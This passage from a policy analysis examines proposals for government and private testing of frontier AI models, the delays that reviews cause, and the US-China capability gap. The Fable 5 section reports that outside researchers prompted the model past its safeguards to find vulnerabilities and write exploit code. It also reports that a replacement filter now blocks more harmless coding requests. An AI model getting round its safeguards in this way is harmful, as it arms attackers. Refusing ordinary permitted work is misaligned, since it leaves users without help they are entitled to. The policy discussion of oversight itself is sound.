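Democrats will control both houses, but they don't all want the same system. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that combines continuous testing by government and outside experts with independent audits before release (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Lau and colleagues report that in the House, Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would leave stricter state laws in place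 and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to keep the subject for their own committees.

President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for compulsory testing, they would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to pass it over his veto.

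## The case for expert testing without a power to block

Testing that leaves the release decision with developers faces much less opposition in Congress. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would write CAISI into law without giving it any power over companies.

Supporters of this middle position want skilled testers, in government or in licensed private organisations, to examine the most capable models and report what they find. They argue that such testing doesn't have to delay a release, that companies share more with testers who can't block one, and that today's tests are too immature to serve as legal standards.

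### Speed, candour and immature tests

If testers need six weeks and the developer is ready after four, the public still gets the model on time, and the developer gets the remaining findings two weeks later. Under preclearance, everyone would wait the extra two weeks. The risk is that testers find a serious problem after release, when the developer could still fix or withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one.

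One argument for denying testers the power to block a release is that companies will be more candid with them. OpenAI and Anthropic have given government testers unprotected models and details of their safeguards, though no law required it. A company that expected the findings to delay its release would have reason to hand over only the legal minimum, send lawyers to the meetings and avoid putting its engineers' doubts in writing.

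Aviation offers a precedent. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. NASA has received more than two million reports, and the FAA does not use them to punish pilots except in cases of accidents or crimes. But pilots gain protection by reporting, while a developer may lose sales if testers find a fault, even if the testers can't block the model. A company with something to hide can also decline the test, so voluntary testing works best with developers that are already careful.

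The immaturity of the tests matters because a legal standard needs a yes-or-no result. Suppose a law forbade the release of any model that completed UK AISI's simulated network attack more than half the time. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts are consistent with a true rate above or below half, and a higher token limit might have changed the result. Testers can explain this uncertainty in a report, but a regulator would have to decide whether to forbid the release. A fixed test would also give developers a target to train for. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI models, says in a statement from Fathom (2026) that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

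Advice based on weak tests is weak too, but testers can correct it as soon as they find a better method, while Congress may take years to amend a law.

### CAISI and the bill to put it into law

CAISI already tests models under voluntary agreements, without a power to block their release, and OpenAI has lobbied for something similar. In its March 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan, the company suggested remaking the American institute as industry's main point of contact with the federal government. Developers that volunteered their models for testing would get relief from state laws on frontier-model security. That August, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies with a federal testing agreement as complying with the state's rules. OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer one federal tester that couldn't block releases over many state regulators, though it could also learn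 from testers who know about classified threats.

The House committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who also co-wrote the FRONTIER Act. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he argues that it is unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency for this work. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) lets companies sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests and denies CAISI's director any regulatory or enforcement authority.

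One clause applies the argument from candour: CAISI could not publish information from a company without its consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. This would make it safer for a company to admit that a safeguard had failed. Read literally, however, the clause would also let a company that expected a state investigation give CAISI its most damaging documents first and then argue that the state could not use them.

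The bill authorises $20 million a year, twice what Congress appropriated for fiscal 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI has about $15 million this year, including part of a loan, so $100 million would bring its funding roughly level with the British institute's.

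Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that CAISI could use more resources because the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The bill would let CAISI hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns.

In February, a bipartisan group of senators introduced its own bill to write CAISI into law, the Future of AI Innovation Act. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that an earlier version cleared committee in 2024 but went no further.

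### Licensed private verifiers

In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have given CAISI $100 million a year and a role in supervising private auditors. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI would license these auditors as "independent verification organizations". According to Cybersecurity Dive, large developers would have to hire one and give it enough access to check their plans for managing catastrophic risk, and the verifier would report to CAISI. Transformer notes that developers would not have to follow the verifier's recommendations.

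The draft would also have overridden many state laws on AI development for three years, which left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress, according to Transformer. Its drafters then split it into separate bills. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of these bills had reached the House floor, though Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December, before they expire.

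The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, includes the rules on verifiers. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the verifier would continually assess whether a company's governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough. Because the verifier would assess the company rather than test each model separately, this need not create a queue before every release. But the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency, so it goes beyond testing and advice.

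Only "very large" developers would need a verifier. PolicyRisk puts the thresholds at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI. Exempting smaller developers answers the objection that audits burden start-ups, but a small company could then train a dangerous model without having to hire a verifier.

Such an audit would establish more if the verifier had more access. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out deception by the company about anything important. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible, so a verifier hired today would still have to trust the company on some points. The audit's conclusions could also become misleading within days or weeks as the company changed its systems, so Brundage and colleagues want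 continuous monitoring as well as periodic audits.

### Research centres as assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Iris Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors within the voluntary review that Trump's June order created. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, already work with the security agencies and have secure facilities. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money.

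The plan would add a technical check on the NSA, which sets the threshold for a covered model and largely decides which models meet it. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. Liu compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the programme through which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies use them. She accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but thinks the centres' existing contracts and staff make both manageable.

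The centres would be independent of AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which pays them. That dependence matters less when they measure a model's cyber abilities than when the department has a stake in a dispute, such as which organisations get early access. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria for that choice.

### State laws on disclosure and audits

California's SB 53, the state's law on safety frameworks and incident reports, normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident to the Office of Emergency Services. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind the law. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, the public may be exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions, but makes them disclose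 the evidence and gives officials a way to check it, so that future laws can rest on better evidence.

SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so much of the checking depends on the state's own expertise, and Ziosi and her co-authors say California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. Another California bill, SB 813, offered an incentive rather than imposing a requirement. As introduced in 2025, it would have let private bodies certify developers that volunteered, and given certified companies a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by their models.

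The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with a national standard. Trahan's planned revision would let stricter state laws stand.

| Arrangement | Who tests or audits? | What must the developer do? | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI | Nothing, unless it signs | In operation | Transformer |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI | Nothing, unless it signs | Passed committee in June; no floor vote by mid-September | House Science Committee; Saxena |
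| Great American AI Act | Licensed verifiers | Hire a verifier and report incidents | Draft, since split into separate bills | DLA Piper; Saxena |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers | Hire a verifier, if very large | Introduced in July; Trahan is rewriting it | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan; Lau and colleagues |
| Research-centre plan | Federally funded centres | Nothing, since the review stays voluntary | Proposal of October 2026 | Federation of American Scientists |
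| California SB 53 | No outside audit required | Publish a framework and report incidents | In force since January 2026 | Ziosi; Tam |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors | Undergo an annual audit | Audits begin in 2028 | Tam |

### Testers that companies and officials can ignore

Supporters of mandatory review object that a company can refuse a voluntary test, as Anthropic reportedly did with UK AISI, or accept it and ignore the results. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought even the Great American AI Act, with its mandatory verifiers, did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

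The government can ignore its own testers too. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI after four days. It also reports that CAISI had little influence on the decision to restrict Mythos and Fable. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and a direct line to the National Security Council. But it would not protect the director from dismissal, and no statute can make a president take the director's advice.

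Congress could require developers to give government testers access to their models but leave the release decision to the developers. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can subpoena evidence but cannot make rules. The board says that recipients adopt more than four in five of its recommendations, partly because it publishes them and the transportation secretary must explain any refusal of those addressed to the department. The House bill would keep CAISI's testing voluntary and let its director decide whether to publish an evaluation. Compulsory access and mandatory publication would make CAISI harder to ignore, but companies might then become less candid.

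### When a report works as a veto

Critics of review worry about the opposite, that everyone will treat an advisory report as binding. This happened with electrical goods. American insurers helped set up Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test products for fire risk. Certification was voluntary, but many shops now refuse to stock uncertified goods, and workplace-safety rules require certification for much electrical equipment.

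Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI, in which governments require audits when they buy AI systems and insurers have clear rules on covering AI risks. This would give developers a reason to fix what auditors find. But if a developer's main customers all insist on a favourable report, it can't earn much without one, and it may have neither the deadline nor the right of appeal that a licensing law could provide. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry already consider the draft bill's auditing regime too aggressive.

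But a hospital might demand a strict audit while a game studio buys the same model without one. Preclearance would keep the model from both. Reports are more likely to work as a veto if all buyers rely on one tester, or if officials use its findings to pressure a company. The House bill's ban on using companies' information for regulation would limit official pressure, but a federal agency could still refuse to buy a model.

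### Who pays the verifier

A verifier has a reason to be lenient if being strict would lose it a client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company, whose accounts concealed large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They also propose disclosing financial ties and writing contracts that stop developers from shopping around for a favourable verdict.

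The Foundation for American Innovation expects competition to keep verifiers honest and fast. It thinks developers will avoid a verifier with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive, and that the Commerce Department can revoke the licence of one that does biased or shoddy work. But developers who choose a verifier on speed and price would not necessarily choose a strict one. Strictness therefore depends largely on the threat of losing a licence, which works only if somebody notices that a verifier has been lenient.

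Waiting for an accident to expose a lenient verifier could take a long time. If it approved five models a year, and one in 50 later turned out to have a serious flaw the verifier should have caught, the first such failure would come after ten years on average. The Commerce Department would therefore need to repeat some of the verifiers' tests itself. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that the government needs its own testers. Government testers would also partly answer Gottheimer's objection that private organisations lack security clearances.

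Paying assessors from public funds, as Liu proposes, removes the direct conflict of interest, but experts still move between testers, companies and government. Among those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one author has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These would make auditors less likely to go easy on a future employer, but would also make it harder to recruit from an already small pool of experts.

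Fathom supports private verifiers but does not think licensing them is enough. It also wants the government to be able to push a company to close gaps in its safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

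## How much delay review causes

Critics of review assume that it delays releases by many days, while supporters of expert testing say that it need not delay them at all. The public usually learns when a model came out, but rarely when it would have come out without a review, so the same review can appear to have caused a long delay or none.

### Counting the added days

The added delay is the number of days by which a review ends after the developer would otherwise have released the model:

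added delay = max(0, review end − planned release)

The zero is there because a review that finishes early doesn't bring the release forward.

A government review delays a release only by the time it runs past the developer's own tests. Suppose those tests start on day 0 and end on day 25, and the developer would release the model that day. A 30-day review that also starts on day 0 adds 5 days. If the review starts only after the tests end, it adds the full 30 days, though officials do the same work. If the developer's tests took 40 days, a review started alongside them would add no delay.

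The delay therefore depends as much on when testing starts as on how long it takes, but starting early means testing an unfinished model. The American framework reportedly asks for a version as close to public release as possible, which leaves less time for the two sets of tests to overlap.

The formula also does not specify how to count repairs. If testers find a serious flaw and the developer spends three weeks fixing it, critics can count those weeks as harmful delay, while supporters can see the fix as the main benefit of review.

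The planned release date is harder to establish. A developer that expects a review may schedule its release a month later from the outset, so the formula gives a delay of zero even though the public waits an extra month. A developer that is running late for its own reasons may also blame officials. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need the company's schedule from before it knew about the review.

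### The record up to June 2026

CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to a Commerce Department figure cited by Tom's Hardware, which doesn't report whether any of them delayed a release. Axios reported that the White House's request to OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 was the first of its kind. If so, officials had not requested a delay after any of the earlier assessments, though a company might have chosen one after reading the results.

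Those assessments are a poor guide to how much delay a formal review would cause. Some covered models that were already public, so there was no release to delay. The rest gave advice that companies could ignore.

Even less information has been public since August, because companies don't have to disclose whether they took part in a review under the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to produce key documents. Most of the public evidence on delay therefore comes from two episodes in June, before the framework existed.

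### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and UK AISI helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Together with private testers and Anthropic's staff, they spent thousands of hours on this testing.

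Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to Rasser, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about this. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, three days after Fable's public release.

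The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the finding was. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. It also says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Rasser wrote in July that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

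Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government allowed a group of American users to use Mythos again. Fortune (2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable was available worldwide again on July 1. The controls lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable for about 19.

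None of this counts as added delay under the formula, because Fable had already been released. Users still lost access to the model, as they would in a delay, and companies that had begun building on it also had to undo their work.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before launching it on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company knew it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect officials to approve each customer or limit the first group to about 20. Two days before the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman. Axios reports that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

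CAISI ran more tests while the first customers used GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI opened the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the limited launch.

If OpenAI would otherwise have released the model to everyone on June 26, the added delay was 13 days. But *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that human testers were to spend two more weeks trying to break the safeguards before launch. Two weeks from June 26 is July 10, one day after the actual release. If OpenAI would have waited for those tests anyway, the formula gives an added delay of zero.

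OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), supports both figures. It says that the company limited the preview at the government's request, but it also attributes the phased release to the model's large gain in abilities and the limits of existing tests. The best estimate of the delay caused by review is therefore a range from 0 to 13 days. Some headlines suggested a longer delay. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) described a launch weeks after its postponement.

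The White House denied delaying anything. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. By that account, OpenAI chose to wait. But the government approved the first customers one by one. Lutnick also wrote, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. A company that read both statements could reasonably conclude that it needed approval.

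### The cost of review or of having no procedure

Critics can treat both episodes as a preview of the delays that review would cause. Officials saw evidence that a safeguard could fail, and the public lost access while they considered it. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. If that is right, officials running a permanent review would keep finding such evidence. The company warned that applying the standard used on Fable to the whole industry would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. A permanent review with that standard would cause more delay than the improvised decisions did.

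Supporters of a formal process blame the delay on the lack of one. Nobody had agreed in advance which findings justified a stop, who would check them or how long the check could take. According to Anthropic, the June 12 letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The department used export controls, which apply to foreigners, but Americans lost access too as a result. The legal basis was also uncertain, and Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over it on June 23. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that, in its settlement with the government, Anthropic agreed to work with it on "protocols and standards" for future models.

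In Fable's case the second explanation is stronger, but a review before release would not have been enough to prevent the shutdown. Government testers had already examined the safeguards, and the finding that alarmed officials came from Amazon. The government lacked a procedure for judging weaknesses reported after testing.

Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a system for scoring jailbreaks. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic is right that older models could do the same things, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. Officials could still dispute the score, but CAISI could test the disputed point in a few days.

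GPT-5.6 is a less clear case. If the model was complete enough to test when OpenAI gave its first previews, a 30-day review starting then would have ended at about the time of the limited launch and added little or no delay. But a 30-day review starting on June 26 would have ended on July 26, 17 days after the public got the model. A settled procedure would have reduced the delay only if it had also made officials start earlier.

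### Delays that developers chose

Later in the year, several developers held back their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August in the training that prepares the company's latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It began to release Astra on September 3. On September 28 it halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It had planned a public release in October. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed its Muse model over safety and security, ETV Bharat reported.

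Anthropic announced the longest of these delays with a stated length. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

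Accounts differ on whether Anthropic also stopped releasing models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says the company paused general releases of new advanced models, while WPXI mentions only the training delay. Scripps News adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the lost time.

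| Episode | Who decided | What had to wait | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Commerce Department | All users | About 19 days | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5, June | Commerce Department | The first US partners to regain access | 14 days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Everyone except approved customers | 0 to 13 days of added delay | Axios; Roytburg and Nolan |
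| OpenAI's latest models, August | OpenAI | Training for release | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's next model, from November | Anthropic | Pretraining | At least six weeks | WPXI |

Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay is more than three times as long as the highest estimate for GPT-5.6. Since a leading developer chose to wait that long, it is hard to argue that a delay of a few weeks must ruin a company. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Many other things affect a single day's share price, but the rise does not fit the prediction that investors would abandon companies that held back their models.

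Companies can handle a delay they choose more easily than one officials impose. Anthropic chose when to delay and is using the time to move engineers to safety work and protect its models against theft. A developer waiting for an official answer can't plan staffing or advertising around an unknown date. Some of the delays companies announce may still be partly due to government, because they fear what officials would do if they didn't hold the model back.

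These holds also affect the formula. If a company postpones a release by two weeks for its own reasons and officials review the model during that time, the review delays the release by up to two weeks less than it otherwise would. OpenAI says it submitted Astra for government review. Some or all of that review may have happened during the August pauses, but outsiders can't tell without the dates.

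### Money, staff and queues

Sources put CAISI's budget at either $10 million or $15 million a year, depending on whether they count a loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the centre's annual allocation of $10 million. Transformer adds $5 million a year because the centre is receiving a $10 million loan over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computing.

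ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. The two sources start from different figures for CAISI's budget, so their implied budgets for UK AISI are close, at roughly $80 million and a little under $90 million respectively. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff, so by Transformer's ratio it has less than twice as much money per employee. CAISI has also lost staff, and it has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months.

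A small staff causes delay when models arrive faster than testers can examine them. If one team handles one model at a time and each review takes 30 days, twelve reviews fill 360 days, or practically the whole year. But developers don't space their releases evenly. If models arrive at random, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts as

average wait = 30 days × b / (2(1 − b))

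where b is the share of the year for which the team is busy. With six models a year, the team is busy about half the time and a model waits 15 days on average. With nine models the wait is 43 days, and with eleven it is about 141 days, several times as long as the review itself.

Adding a second review team can greatly reduce delay. Neil Chilson counted six frontier releases in three months. If they had arrived 15 days apart and each review had taken 30 days, one team would have started the sixth review 75 days late, while two teams would have had no queue. To avoid delay, an agency needs spare staff who are sometimes idle, and a legislature looking for savings may regard them as waste.

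CAISI worked faster than in this example. It did 40 assessments between November 2023 and May 2026, or 16 a year, so it must have worked on several at once or finished many in less than 30 days. Companies can also help government testers. OpenAI sent its experts to Washington, and Anthropic has promised staff and computing power.

A backlog of reviews delays a release only if the model needs approval first. Under the June order, a shortage of testers would mainly leave reviews unfinished rather than delay releases.

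### Thirty days and a seven-week lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that a leading model keeps its lead in capability for a median of about 49 days. A 30-day delay is about 61% of that time. The 13 days that GPT-5.6 may have lost are about 27%, and the 5 days in the example of overlapping tests are about 10%.

A review shortens a developer's lead only if its competitors don't wait as well. If a review delays one model by 30 days and doesn't delay the next company's, the median lead shrinks from 49 days to 19. Half of all leads are shorter than the median, and a model that would have led for less than 30 days would be surpassed before its release.

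Many customers stay with a product after a slightly better one appears, so a lead in tests does not necessarily bring a lead in sales. Still, the short median lead in tests explains why companies worry about a delay that looks small compared with David Sacks's estimate of the American lead over China.

### Who waits

If review delayed a new frontier model, most businesses that use these models would still get it at the same time. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, conclude that a shared delay doesn't by itself change who is ahead in most markets. A company loses ground if a competitor becomes a trusted partner and it doesn't. A delay also hurts companies that soon need something in the new model, such as a bug fix. If a developer has already fixed a known bug in its next model, a 30-day hold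 leaves customers with the bug for another month, and small companies may have to divert engineers to work around it.

When a new model is delayed, users lose whatever it does better than the best model still available. During the June shutdown, Anthropic's other models kept running, so a company that relied on Fable could go back to an older one. For routine office work, the difference may be small. Hayes and colleagues advise companies to make switching between models easy and to avoid promising customers features that depend on an unreleased model.

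Some costs outlast the delay. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter on Fable more often blocks harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Delays can hurt people who defend computer networks the most, because they have the most to gain from a new model. OpenAI objected to the restrictions on GPT-5.6 partly because they kept the best tools from these defenders, and it said the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. The June shutdown cut off partners who were already using Mythos 5 for defence. The first American organisations regained access after two weeks, but when the controls ended on June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones.

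The June order tries to help defenders by giving trusted partners a model before the public gets it. Suppose a hospital's network has a flaw that a new model can find, and the hospital needs 20 days to repair it. If the hospital and the public get the model on the same day, attackers may have up to 20 days to exploit the flaw. If the hospital is a trusted partner and gets the model four weeks early, it can finish the repair before the public release. A hospital that isn't a trusted partner gets this protection only if its software suppliers are partners and repair the flaw for everyone.

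Even trusted partners must wait for the government's review to end. The wait does them little harm if attackers can't find a flaw without the new model, because attackers don't have it either. But if another available model can find the flaw, each day of delay gives attackers another day to exploit it while defenders work with weaker tools. This question arose with Amazon's report on Fable. If the older models could do what Anthropic says they could, the shutdown deprived defenders of a tool while doing very little to hinder attackers.

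## Whether later release helps Chinese and open-weight developers

A late American release can affect three gaps between the United States and China. The public gap is the distance between the best models people can buy or download from each country. The internal gap is the distance between the best models each country's developers have built, released or not. The market gap is the difference in customers and revenue.

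A delay can narrow the public gap without narrowing the other two gaps. David Sacks's warning that "every month counts" is about abilities and Dean Ball's warning is about sales, so a delay could prove one warning right without proving the other right.

### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score on an index that combines many tests and counts back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The newest models in the data are from December 2025, so the seven-month average covers three years and does not include 2026.

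Epoch AI reports that open-weight models from all countries have lagged closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Although nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, this figure is not directly comparable with the one for Chinese models, because it covers a shorter, later period and includes open models from outside China. Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag for open models at three months.

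Other groups have measured narrower sets of skills. UK AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute tested cyber skills, from finding security flaws to carrying out long attacks, according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, a Swedish report on the same study. Chinese models could be further behind or closer in other fields. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and an advocate of open models, compared the length of task that open and closed models can complete and put the lag at about 4.4 months, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

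CAISI's figure is the highest. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine sets of tasks covering cyberattacks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and concluded that it was about eight months behind. The method comes from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

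p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as capable as American models only two months old. Its results differ from CAISI's largely because the two used different tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 percent, respectively. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, even without meaning to, so unpublished tests are better evidence.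 CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results. However, CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win. Still, even DeepSeek's technical paper puts the model three to six months behind the best, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
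| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models on a combined index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models from any country | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Chinese open-weight models and closed models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | NDTV; Dagens PS |
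| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models on nine sets of tasks | About 8 months | CAISI |

Stanford University's AI Index seems to contradict all of these. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes its finding that the gap "has effectively closed", since Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. But a small difference in score can correspond to a long lag in development. The two models CAISI compared were six points apart on its science questions, although one was about eight months behind overall.

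The lag also jumps with each model release. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, after several American releases, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Later in the autumn, Chinese developers seemed to be losing ground. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States restricts chip rentals abroad and American companies make their models harder to copy.

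All these estimates date models by their public release, so they measure the gap between released models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argued in December 2026 that the gap between internal models is wider, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in house for months while Chinese developers tend to rush to release theirs. The essay adds two months for this, which would make the internal gap about nine months. The two months are the author's personal estimate, which outsiders can't check without knowing when each company finished its models.

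### What followers learn from released models

ChinaTalk's essay disputes the rivalry argument's premise that Chinese developers would keep their pace if Americans released later. It compares them to a cyclist riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind and keeping up takes less effort. If the leader slows down, the follower loses some of that help. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a similar comparison to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but can't overtake it.

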